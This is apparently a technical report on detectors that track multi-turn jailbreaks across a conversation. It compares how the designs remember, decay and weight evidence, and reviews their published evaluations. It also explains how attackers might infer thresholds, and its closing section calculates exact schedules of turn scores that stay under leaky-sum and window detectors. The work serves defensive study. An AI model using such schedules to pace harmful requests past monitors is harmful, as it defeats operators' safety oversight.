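# Adaptive attacks on jailbreak detectors that remember the conversation

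## What is a conversation-aware detector, and what might an attacker know about it?

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the prohibited help anyway. Some jailbreaks fit in one message, but a multi-turn jailbreak is spread over several, and no single message has to look alarming. A conversation-aware detector, or memory-based detector, is a program that runs beside the model and decides at each turn whether to raise an alarm, based partly on earlier turns. The operator can set an alarm to block the reply, warn the user, switch the conversation to stricter rules, or only make a log entry.

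The simpler arrangement is a filter that scores each message alone. It works like an attendant at a lift with a 600-kilogram limit who weighs passengers one at a time and turns away anyone above 150 kilograms. The attendant checks each passenger correctly but doesn't track the total, so eight passengers of 90 kilograms each can board and put the lift 120 kilograms over its limit.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this situation by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates a policy; every turn, scored alone, stays below the filter's threshold; and some function that scores each turn together with its history reaches its own threshold. The third condition excludes conversations whose history holds no usable sign of harm, which a detector can't catch however much it remembers. Their examples include a user who gathers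 harmless facts about a person until the answers together identify that person, and a conversation that starts as routine help and moves by small steps towards a prohibited goal.

### Scores, thresholds and memory

A turn score is the risk score a detector gives to a single message or exchange. The detector computes a conversation score either by combining the turn scores or directly from the whole history. It raises an alarm when the conversation score reaches a set value, called the threshold.

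Four turns in a conversation might score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. A message-by-message filter with a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them. An additional detector with a conversation threshold of 1.0 could combine the same four scores in different ways.

| Turn | Turn score | Plain sum | Decay: old total halves each turn | Window: last two turns only | Weighting: opening turn counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
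| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Alarm | none | turn 3 | none | none | turn 4 |

Decay is how quickly earlier turns lose influence, the window is how many recent turns count, and weighting is how much each turn or signal contributes. In the example, decay and the short window each prevent the alarm altogether. The change in weighting delays the alarm by one turn, so the model answers the third message before it goes off.

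Why would anyone give up the plain sum, then? Because it never forgets. A harmless user whose messages score 0.05 apiece would set off the alarm at the twentieth turn. Forgetting protects people who talk for a long time, and the same forgetting leaves room for an attacker who knows how fast it happens. (The formulas in real detectors are more elaborate than these.)

Two rates describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a detector that scores turns by matching suspicious phrases. It flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Even at that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would get about 12,000 false alarms.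 Nearly all the attacks were synthetic conversations that Corll assembled from sentences in a public collection of adversarial prompts.

Operators therefore tend to set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. In early experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic calibrated detectors to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic in a trial run. Harmless traffic largely determines the threshold, which limits how far an operator can move it when an attacker discovers it.

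AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation; 1.0 means a perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. A flaw in the test set can inflate it. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, those in the positive class all have three user turns and those in the negative class all have one. Mishra and colleagues point out that counting turns is therefore enough to get an AUROC of 1.0, and their own main test set gives both classes eight turns. A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who only has to stay under the one threshold in use.

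### The model, the detector and the judge

An attack can fail because the model refuses, the detector stops it, or whoever scores the test decides the answer was not harmful enough to count. The model, detector and scorer are separate, and each makes its own errors.

The model's own refusals come from its training. The detector is a separate program that can block a reply the model would otherwise give. The judge is used only in tests, to decide afterwards whether an attack succeeded. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, formally separates the judge from the monitor that a deployed system can use. One difference is that the judge scores the output against the attacker's stated target, while a deployed detector has no access to that target.

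In one experiment from the Anthropic work, for example, the model was Claude Opus 4. The detector was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, which the team had trained further to score Opus's reply in the context of the conversation while Opus was still writing it. The judge was a set of language models that graded replies against a rubric for each question. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's reply.

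Slipping past the detector is only part of a successful attack, and doing so can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two ways of disguising requests and replies. Accuracy was 74.2% without disguise, 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A study that counts only missed alarms would count an attack as successful even if the answers were of little use.

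Test sets are inconsistent about the same distinction. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak when the user makes an attempt, and others only when the assistant produces disallowed content. An alarm on a failed attempt is correct under the first convention but may be a false positive under the second. Recall figures from two datasets are therefore hard to compare without knowing which convention each dataset follows.

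### How much the models stop by themselves

How much the detector has to catch depends on the model behind it. The largest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the network company Cisco. It tested 15 closed models (models whose internals the vendor keeps private) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single-turn prompts, 2,006 per model, and 1,456 multi-turn conversations containing 6,986 attacks.

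Depending on the model, single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% for single-turn attacks to 24.68% for multi-turn attacks, and the rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, but 11.16% of multi-turn attacks against it succeeded. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88.30%, with its reasoning mode off, compared with 43.47% with it on.

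But three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn tests. Nova Micro's rate fell from 64.91% to 30.85%, Nova Lite's improved by almost 35 percentage points, and Nova 2 Lite's fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, the best multi-turn result in the study. Cisco therefore did not find that more turns weaken every model. The single-turn and multi-turn attacks also came from different sets, so the gap between the two rates reflects differences in the attacks as well as the effect of extra turns.

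I would also be wary of the decimals in the success rates, because the rates count individual attacks, and each conversation contained about five on average.

Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so margins of error based on the number of attacks are probably too narrow.

Conley and Chang tested models without the content filters and other layers that vendors and customers put around them, so we can't tell from their figures whether a conversation-aware detector would have caught the attacks. Cisco concludes from the study that protection has to move outside the model. That is a reasonable inference from an 88.30% success rate, though Cisco also sells a product of this kind. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang claims only that such layers lower the risk without removing it.

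The weakness was known earlier. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 537 multi-turn jailbreaks (2,912 prompts) from human testers. The testers had success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates in automated single-turn tests.

### What the attacker may know

Cisco's attackers adapted to the model's replies, rephrasing after a refusal. An adaptive attacker in the sense that matters for detectors designs or adjusts the attack to the particular defence, and how well that works depends on what the attacker knows. Five levels are worth separating:

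1. **Nothing.** The attacker reuses methods that worked elsewhere. A static test, which runs a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence, measures performance against this attacker.
2. **Alarms or refusals only.** The attacker can send messages and see whether, and at which turn, the conversation stops. The signal is murky, because a refusal may come from the model or from the detector.
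3. **The design.** The attacker knows, say, that the detector adds up turn scores and lets old ones decay, but does not know the numbers.
4. **The exact parameters.** The attacker knows the threshold, decay, window and weights, and could work out the conversation score by hand from the turn scores. Predicting the turn score of a new message may still be guesswork.
5. **A running copy.** The attacker can score any conversation privately, as often as they like, without a single alarm reaching the operator.

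The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses a coarser scale. A black-box attacker can query the system but knows little or nothing else about it, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, for example knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. This report uses "adaptive" more broadly, because an attacker who sees only the detector's alarms can also adjust to them.

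When a detector is published, the upper levels of attacker knowledge can become the same. Corll released the scoring algorithm, the phrase library and the test software as open source, and the paper lists the default parameters. Anyone who runs that detector unchanged should expect attackers to have a copy. Tests often assume an attacker who knows much less. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of language models as judges, describes an attacker who knows the filtering rules or the detection mechanism but leaves that attacker to future work.

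### Why secrecy is a weak defence

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Machine-learning security researchers have adopted this principle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defender cannot reasonably expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker has no direct access to it. The paper calls success against an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" that does not show how well the defence will hold up later.

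They allow some secrets, on two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but a detector's threshold meets neither well. The defender can change the threshold quickly, but a much lower one flags too many harmless users and a much higher one lets more attacks through, so the replacement will be close to the original.

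Extraction is the harder problem, because an attacker who can see alarms can learn how the detector works without a leak. If a conversation with a total of 0.9 passes and one with a total of 1.1 does not, the threshold lies between them. If the same risky turns cause an alarm when they are close together but not when they are far apart, old evidence must be fading or dropping out of the count. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) made the general point, citing work from 2005 in which Lowd and Meek used machine learning to reverse-engineer deployed classifiers.

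The inference is harder in practice than the arithmetic implies, because the attacker does not see the turn scores, cannot always tell a detector's block from a model's refusal, and may lose the account partway through. Operators can also hide some alarms. In the two-stage version of Anthropic's system, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to a more accurate one, and a flag at the first stage does not by itself cause a refusal.

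Secrecy therefore makes a detector somewhat harder to attack. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly argues that an adversary will probably adapt to a specific confidence threshold, but with more effort. An operator has good reason to keep the numbers private, even though attackers may still learn them.

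## How do these detectors remember earlier turns?

Some detectors keep one or two numbers per conversation, while others keep a list of what the model has disclosed, a learned summary, or the whole transcript. What a detector stores affects how much an attacker who learns its settings can do with them. Decay, window and weighting are explicit settings in some designs and by-products of training in others.

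### Averages

The simplest memory is an average of the turn scores. In the version that Corll examines, later turns count for more:

C = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1 + (i − 1)/(n − 1)

C is the conversation score, n is the number of turns, sᵢ is the score of turn i, and wᵢ is the weight of turn i. The weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the latest.

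If every turn has the same score s, the numerator is s × (w₁ + … + wₙ). The sum of the weights cancels, so the conversation score C equals s. Two turns at 0.5 therefore get the same conversation score as twenty turns at 0.5, which is 0.5.

The ceiling also applies when the turn scores differ. If m is the highest score, no term wᵢsᵢ can exceed wᵢm, so C cannot exceed m. This holds for any positive weights, including weights that decay with age. An average with a threshold of 0.7 therefore misses every conversation that a message-by-message filter with the same threshold would miss.

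Corll ran the average on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user turn contained a suspicious phrase. A persistent attack at 0.5 scores higher than one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, although the paper says they score the same. Three clean turns followed by one at 0.5 average only 0.17. An operator could use that difference by giving the average its own threshold of, say, 0.4, but twenty suspicious turns would still count for no more than two.

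### A peak plus a proportion

Corll's replacement, Peak + Accumulation, starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. The turn scores come from a library of text patterns, sorted into categories with fixed weights: 0.5 for phrases that try to change the model's role, 0.4 for phrases that plant an instruction for later, and 0.3 each for claims of permission and for probing the rules. A message scores the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The conversation score is

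C = peak + 0.45 × (matching turns ÷ all turns) + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

"Peak" is the highest turn score so far, a matching turn is one that scores above zero, and "categories" is the number of different categories matched anywhere in the conversation (the term is zero if there are none). The detector adds a bonus of 0.2 when turn scores rise at least three turns in a row, and another of 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps C at 1 and blocks the request when C reaches 0.7, so the repetition bonus alone is enough to block a request.

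Corll works through three conversations of four turns each. The last column adds the weighted average for comparison.

| Turn scores | Categories | Calculation | C | Decision | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 | 0.4125 | allow | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.15 | 0.875 | block | 0.23 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 × 0.45 | 0.95 | block | 0.50 |

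The peak never fades, however long the conversation goes on, but the second term depends on the proportion of turns that match, so harmless turns lower it. Two matching turns out of two add 0.45, and so do twenty out of twenty. The formula therefore has a higher ceiling than the average but still doesn't accumulate evidence. One role-changing phrase in a two-turn conversation gives 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, which the detector blocks, but six such phrases in a twenty-turn conversation give 0.5 + 0.135 = 0.635, which it allows.

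A running total would keep growing with each suspicious turn. Corll cites CUSUM, a running-total method for detecting changes in a data series, as an inspiration. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes a privacy-leak detector that does use a running total. It adds up the turn-to-turn changes in the model's internal activations along a direction associated with leaking private data, and flags the conversation when the total passes a threshold.

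### How far the 90.8% can be trusted

Peak + Accumulation had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.20% in a test on 10,654 conversations, 588 of which were attacks. These included the nine handwritten ones. For the other 579, Corll took 5,529 sentences from about 82,000 adversarial prompts, sorted them under four of the detector's own categories, and assembled them into conversations. The attacker persists with one category in 179 of these, combines several in 300, and escalates after a harmless opening in 100. A test built this way mainly checks that the formula combines matches as intended, and we learn little from it about attackers who word things differently.

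The labels also favour the detector on one set of conversations. Corll included 60 conversations that each had a single injection sentence among three or four harmless turns, and labelled them harmless. The detector allowed all 60, which counts as a perfect result even though an attacker may need only one such sentence.

Corll attributes the 54 missed attacks to low category weights and low proportions of matching turns. In 39 of them, the attacker used only a category with weight 0.3, and not in every turn. Such a conversation needs matches in at least 89% of its turns to reach a score of 0.7, and matches in three out of four turns give only 0.6375. The other 15 were escalating attacks whose harmless opening turns lowered the proportion of matches.

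The choice of 0.45 also depends on how the attacks were built. When Corll raised this factor from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition and explains that an attack that matches a 0.3 category in every turn scores 0.3 plus the factor, so all such attacks cross the threshold of 0.7 together. Real attacks would probably be less uniform, so recall would probably rise more gradually as the factor increased.

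According to the paper, Corll chose the settings on one set of conversations and tested them once on another. But the chart of the tuning runs lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the final test, and the rates at 0.45 are identical in both. If the chart is labeled correctly, the headline figures come from the conversations used for tuning and are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

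Corll also tested the detector on two datasets but left them out of the results. One contains attacks in the style of Crescendo, a method that opens with innocuous questions and escalates by building on the model's own answers. The other contains social engineering attempts. Recall was 0% on both, whether the turn scores were combined with the weighted average or with Peak + Accumulation. Corll excludes the datasets because the attackers use no injection phrases and pattern matching can't follow a change of topic. That describes the tool's scope fairly, but the detector still misses the gradual attacks for which people most want a memory. Every turn in them scores zero, so no way of combining the scores helps.

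### Drift, disclosures and refusals

Conversational Risk Accumulation, a framework from Mishra and colleagues, tracks three signals and uses a different kind of memory for each. It does not depend on suspicious phrases.

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic:

S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

Here e₀ is an embedding of the user's opening request and eₜ is an embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. S₁ is therefore 0 when the topic hasn't changed and about 1 when the two texts are unrelated, with a theoretical maximum of 2. Because S₁ always compares the current summary with the opening request, many small steps away from the opening topic add up to a large distance. S₁ falls again if the user returns to that topic.

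The second signal is a record of what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place:

S₂ = (sum over entities k of Wₖ × aₖ²) / (sum over entities k of Wₖmax)

For entity k, aₖ is the fraction of its listed attributes that the model has disclosed, Wₖ is the total sensitivity of those disclosures, and Wₖmax is the total if the model disclosed every listed attribute. For a person, the attributes might include name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute has a weight of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.35, depending on whether it is public, internal, confidential or restricted.

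The square makes the last disclosures count most. For one person with six attributes of equal weight, S₂ is 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.125, after three disclosures, 0.58 after five, and 1 after six. In the basic version, recorded disclosures do not decay. For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues recommend keeping only the riskiest and most recently mentioned entities and letting old disclosures decay, which would give an attacker a reason to wait.

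Refusals supply the third signal. The detector marks each reply as 1 if it contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 if it complies, fits a straight line through the marks in a six-turn window, and takes the negative of the slope:

S₃ = −(slope of the refusal marks over the window)

A positive S₃ means the model is refusing less than before. (The paper reverses the marks in one place, which would reverse the sign.) Suppose a model refuses six times and then complies on the next six turns. Over those six turns, S₃ is 0.14, 0.23, 0.26, 0.23, 0.14 and 0. The signal responds to the change but returns to zero once the window contains only compliant replies, even though the model is still complying. Mishra and colleagues state that detection takes at least as many turns as the window is long. However, the formula gives a non-zero slope after a single compliant reply, so the actual delay depends on the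 threshold.

A fixed weighted sum combines the signals:

C = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 0.5, and κ sets its steepness. By default, the system issues a warning when C reaches 0.45. With these weights, it is hard for C to reach that level without the disclosure record. If the user has moved to an unrelated topic (S₁ = 1) and refusals are collapsing, but the record is empty, C stays below 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.375. The system could still react, because each signal also has its own warning level.

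### Memory learned from examples

Mishra and colleagues keep the weighted sum mostly to explain alarms, because it separated attacks from harmless conversations poorly in their tests. For detection, they use a small recurrent network, a model that reads one turn at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each turn to the next. At every turn it uses eight features: the three signals, the length of the reply, the position of the turn, the number of newly disclosed entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from the operator's existing message-by-message filter.

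The network is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, with two layers of 128 numbers each. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use a larger GRU and write out how it updates its memory:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

zₜ = σ(W_z eₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r eₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

The hidden state after turn t is hₜ, and eₜ is the embedding of the current message. The candidate h̃ₜ is what the network would store if it overwrote its memory. The update gate zₜ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each entry to overwrite, and the reset gate rₜ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and tanh squeezes numbers to between −1 and 1. Training sets the values in W, U and b.

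If an entry of zₜ were 0.5 at every turn, that part of the old state would halve each time, as in the decay column of the earlier four-turn example. At 0.1, about 35% of it would remain after ten turns. In a GRU, however, zₜ depends on the message and the state so far, so there is no single decay rate. A dull message may leave the state almost unchanged, while a change of subject may erase part of it. An attacker therefore can't look up the decay rate in the detector's settings, but one who can run a copy of the detector could measure how its score responds to different sequences of messages.

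A network can also learn a false pattern from its training examples, such as that long conversations are attacks. To discourage this, Mishra and colleagues add a second output that predicts the conversation's length from the hidden state, and train the network to make that prediction fail. A variant called CRA-Net DA does the same for the type of attack, so that the hidden state depends less on the attack types in the training data.

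DeepContext's GRU has three layers, each with a state of 2,048 numbers however long the conversation gets. The classifier takes the current message as input along with the state, so that the memory doesn't obscure a blatant request. Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, though the test wasn't independent because they work at its vendor, Highflame. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks, compared with 61% for the best of nine other detectors, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 3.5% of the harmless conversations, far more than the 0.1% of exchanges to which Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their early detectors.

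### A score that ends the conversation

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, take another route: they ask a language model for several judgements at each turn and combine the answers in a short formula. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation and decides whether its course is safe or unsafe, looking for escalation, role-play set-ups and earlier turns that prepare the ground for a harmful request. A third sometimes checks whether a reply might help someone do harm. The score for turn i is

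F = R + Λ × Ω, where Λ = 1 − (R − 1)/4 and Ω = √(αH² + βA²)

R is the rating of the current message. H equals a constant γ if the previous turn's verdict on the history was "unsafe", and 0 otherwise; A works the same way for the verdict on the model's previous answer. The constants α and β weight the two verdicts. Λ reduces the influence of the past as the current message gets riskier, from full influence at R = 1 to none at R = 5.

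THRD answers normally when F is at most 2.0, answers under added safety constraints when F is between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses when F is above 3.5. It therefore refuses any message rated 4 or 5, whatever came before. It refuses a message rated 3 only if Ω is above 1, a message rated 2 only if Ω is above 2, and the mildest message only if Ω is above 2.5.

The formula also adds a penalty δ when F has not fallen over three consecutive turns. Ma and colleagues describe this as a penalty for rising risk, but as written it also applies when scores stay level, so a conversation of uniformly harmless messages would receive it too. How much this matters depends on the size of δ.

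The only numbers the detector carries forward are the previous turn's verdicts and the recent scores needed for the trend. For longer memory, it uses a prompt to reread the conversation history. It checks the model's answer after the user has received it, so a helpful reply to an attacker raises the score only at the next turn.

After THRD refuses once, it refuses all later turns without evaluating them, so the effect of a refusal never decays. Ma and colleagues tested this rule on Llama-3-8B using X-Teaming, an automated attack in which several language models plan and revise a conversation. The attack succeeded 86.7% of the time without a defence, 1.59% with the full system, and 5.15% when THRD evaluated each turn afresh after a refusal. Removing the prompt that checks the history had a larger effect, raising the success rate to 26.07%, and removing the prompt that rates the current message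 raised it to 25.37%.

By contrast, the exact weighting of the past made little difference. With Λ fixed at 1, so that the past always counted in full, a different attack, Tempest, succeeded 0.32% of the time against one model and 1.91% against another. With the published formula, the rates were 0.57% and 0.85%. These attacks weren't designed around the formula, so they are weak evidence of what someone who knew it could do.

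With permanent refusal, one mistaken refusal ends a harmless user's conversation. If a system wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations would end early. Ma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on single messages (12.4% for one model and 18.8% for the other, on a set designed to provoke them), so their results don't show how many harmless conversations would end this way. They acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose systems. The method is also slow, taking 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card, mostly to reread the history.

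### Reading the whole transcript

The remaining option is to store everything and let a model decide what matters. A guard model is a language model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe, and whether it has any memory depends on how the operator uses it. *TRACE* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama Guard 3 originally scored individual messages, and adapts it by supplying the full conversation and an instruction to consider where the user's requests are leading.

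A guard model that receives the whole conversation may still judge only part of it. According to *LLaVAShield* (2025), Llama Guard 4 judges only the speaker of the final turn in a single call, so assessing both the user and the assistant required two calls. Guard models also differ in when they judge a reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that judges a reply once it is complete and another that checks each token, or piece of a word, as the assistant produces it.

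A guard model relies on attention, which a transformer (the standard type of language model) uses to calculate how much each token should draw on every other token, rather than on a decay constant or a formula for weighting turns. The attention weights depend on the text and on training. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the conversation's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. *Defensive M2S* (2026) reduces this computation by compressing the conversation to about 5% of its length before the guard model reads it, which adds another step where evidence can get lost.

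Giving the model more of the transcript does not reliably help. Albrethsen and colleagues compared guard models that read the full conversation with the same models reading only the last five turns. They report F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with five turns, while GPT-5 nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.58 and 0.65. Qwen3Guard scored 0.51 either way. More context probably fails to help because harmless text dilutes the few passages that matter. But the researchers also point out that a user can evade a sliding window by spreading an attack over more turns than the window holds.

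Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, varied the window more systematically. Their detector works out how a text would push the model's parameters if the model were to begin a compliant reply, and compares that push with the one from known unsafe prompts. The conversation score is the highest score of any window:

C = max over t of G(xₜ₋W₊₁, …, xₜ)

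G is the similarity score, xₜ is the user's message at turn t, and W is the number of messages in a window. Because the detector takes the maximum, a high score lasts for the rest of the conversation, but evidence from two messages can combine only if they fall within the same window.

They ran it on the 537 human-written jailbreaks that Li, Han and colleagues had collected and on 2,000 real conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was highest, at 0.81, when the detector scored single messages and never combined evidence across turns. It was 0.76 for windows of three, and 0.74 for both windows of seven and the full history. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full history did best, at 0.59, and every window scored between 0.55 and 0.57. The Qwen scores are so close to chance that I wouldn't draw a rule about window length from them, except that an operator has to test it on the model in use.

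### Attention over turns

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, is designed to keep the detail of a transcript with less computation. A first transformer reads each turn separately and produces one summary vector for the turn and one vector for each token. A second, smaller transformer then compares the summary vectors, using their order and who was speaking, and can also draw on the token vectors from any turn.

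To reach a decision, the detector combines the turns into one vector:

v = a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₙoₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Here oᵢ is the second transformer's output for turn i, and aᵢ is the weight that attention gives it. The detector adds v to another summary of the conversation and converts the result into a probability of a jailbreak. Although v is also a weighted average, the ceiling from the start of the section doesn't apply, because v averages descriptions of turns, not risk scores, and each description already reflects the other turns. Several turns that look harmless alone can therefore produce a high probability together.

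Splitting the work saves a lot of computation. With 24 turns of 256 tokens each, a transformer that reads the conversation as one text compares about 37.7 million pairs of tokens per layer. Reading the turns separately reduces this to about 1.6 million, and the second level adds relatively few comparisons.

On 14,038 conversations, the detector had a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative tested, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second transformer with a plain average of the turn summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%, which is good evidence that the weighting matters. However, 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks were generated for the benchmark, mostly in styles that the training data also covers, so the result applies best to familiar kinds of attack.

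The researchers also found that attention concentrates on the first few turns in harmless conversations and spreads towards later turns in jailbreaks. At turn 21, attention to individual tokens was about 16 times as high in jailbreaks as in harmless conversations. Conversation length may explain part of that difference, because the average for a late turn depends on how many conversations of each kind get that far.

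The detector learns how much weight to give each turn, but it keeps only the 24 most recent turns and the first 256 tokens of each. User and assistant messages count as separate turns, so 24 turns are about twelve exchanges. The longest conversation in the test set has 102 turns.

### What each design stores, forgets and costs

The processing times below come from different machines and conversations of different lengths, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For example, the Conversational Risk Accumulation signals take 73 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation on an ordinary processor, but 1,743 milliseconds at 128 turns, because the reference software recomputes them from the whole history every time.

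| Design | What it stores | What it forgets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Turn scores and their order | Nothing outright, but harmless turns dilute old evidence | A few arithmetic operations |
| Peak + Accumulation | Highest turn score, share of matching turns, categories matched, recent patterns | The peak never fades; harmless turns lower the share | Microseconds per request |
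| Conversational Risk Accumulation signals | Opening topic, record of disclosures, recent refusals | Refusals outside the six-turn window; old disclosures if the operator turns on decay | 73 ms per turn at 8 turns, 1,743 ms at 128 |
| Recurrent network (DeepContext) | Fixed-size hidden state | Whatever the learned gates overwrite | 19 ms per turn |
| THRD | Transcript, last verdicts, recent scores, whether it has refused | Verdicts older than one turn, unless the history check finds the evidence again; never a refusal | 15 to 22 seconds per turn |
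| Sliding window with maximum score | Last W user messages and the highest window score | Links between messages more than W − 1 turns apart | One gradient calculation per turn |
| Guard model on the full transcript | All text that fits into the model's input | Nothing by rule, but relevant passages can get lost in long text | 84 ms for 8 turns with a small Llama Guard 3; rises with length |
| Hierarchical attention transformer | Token and summary vectors for up to 24 turns | Everything before the last 24 turns and after the first 256 tokens of a turn | About 1.6 million token pairs per layer for reading 24 full turns, compared with 37.7 million for one long text |

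## How much can pass unnoticed when decay, window and weighting are known?

DeepContext, THRD and the other published detectors are too complicated for an exact calculation of how much can pass unnoticed, because trained models produce their turn scores and often their memory too. The amount can be calculated exactly for three much simpler detectors, which forget by gradual decay, by keeping only a window of recent turns, or by subtracting a fixed amount every turn.

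The undetected budget is the largest total of turn scores that can pass in T turns without an alarm. We assume that turn scores are never negative, that the conversation score starts at zero, and that the detector raises an alarm when the conversation score reaches h. We also assume that the attacker knows every setting and can produce any turn score, which is more than a real attacker could manage. If the conversation score is the plain sum of all turn scores, the budget is just under h, however long the conversation lasts.

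### Three detectors with exact answers

A leaky sum multiplies its old value by a factor a, between 0 and 1, and adds the new turn score:

R(t) = a × R(t − 1) + s(t)

The decay column in the opening four-turn example is a leaky sum with a = 0.5. To find the budget, rearrange the formula to s(t) = R(t) − a × R(t − 1) and add up all T turns. Every R except the last appears twice, once in full and once multiplied by −a, so

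s(1) + … + s(T) = R(T) + (1 − a) × [R(1) + … + R(T − 1)]

Without an alarm, every R is below h, so the total is below

h × [1 + (1 − a)(T − 1)]

An attacker can get as close to this limit as they like with one turn that scores just under h, followed by turns that each score (1 − a)h to replace what has decayed. With h = 1, a = 0.8 and T = 20, one turn scores near 1 and nineteen score near 0.2, for a total just under 4.8. With a = 0.95, the later turns can score only 0.05 each, and the limit is 1.95.

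A window detector adds up only the last w turn scores. Its budget can be found by splitting the T turns into blocks of w, with a shorter last block if necessary. Each block fits inside one window, so its scores must total less than h to pass unnoticed. The budget is therefore h times the number of blocks, which is T/w rounded up. For h = 1, T = 20 and w = 6, there are four blocks, so the limit is 4. An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this limit with scores just under 1 at turns 1, 7, 13 and 19, because each one leaves the window just as the next arrives.

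CUSUM, the running-total method that Corll cites as an inspiration, subtracts a fixed allowance k at every turn and never goes below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + s(t) − k)

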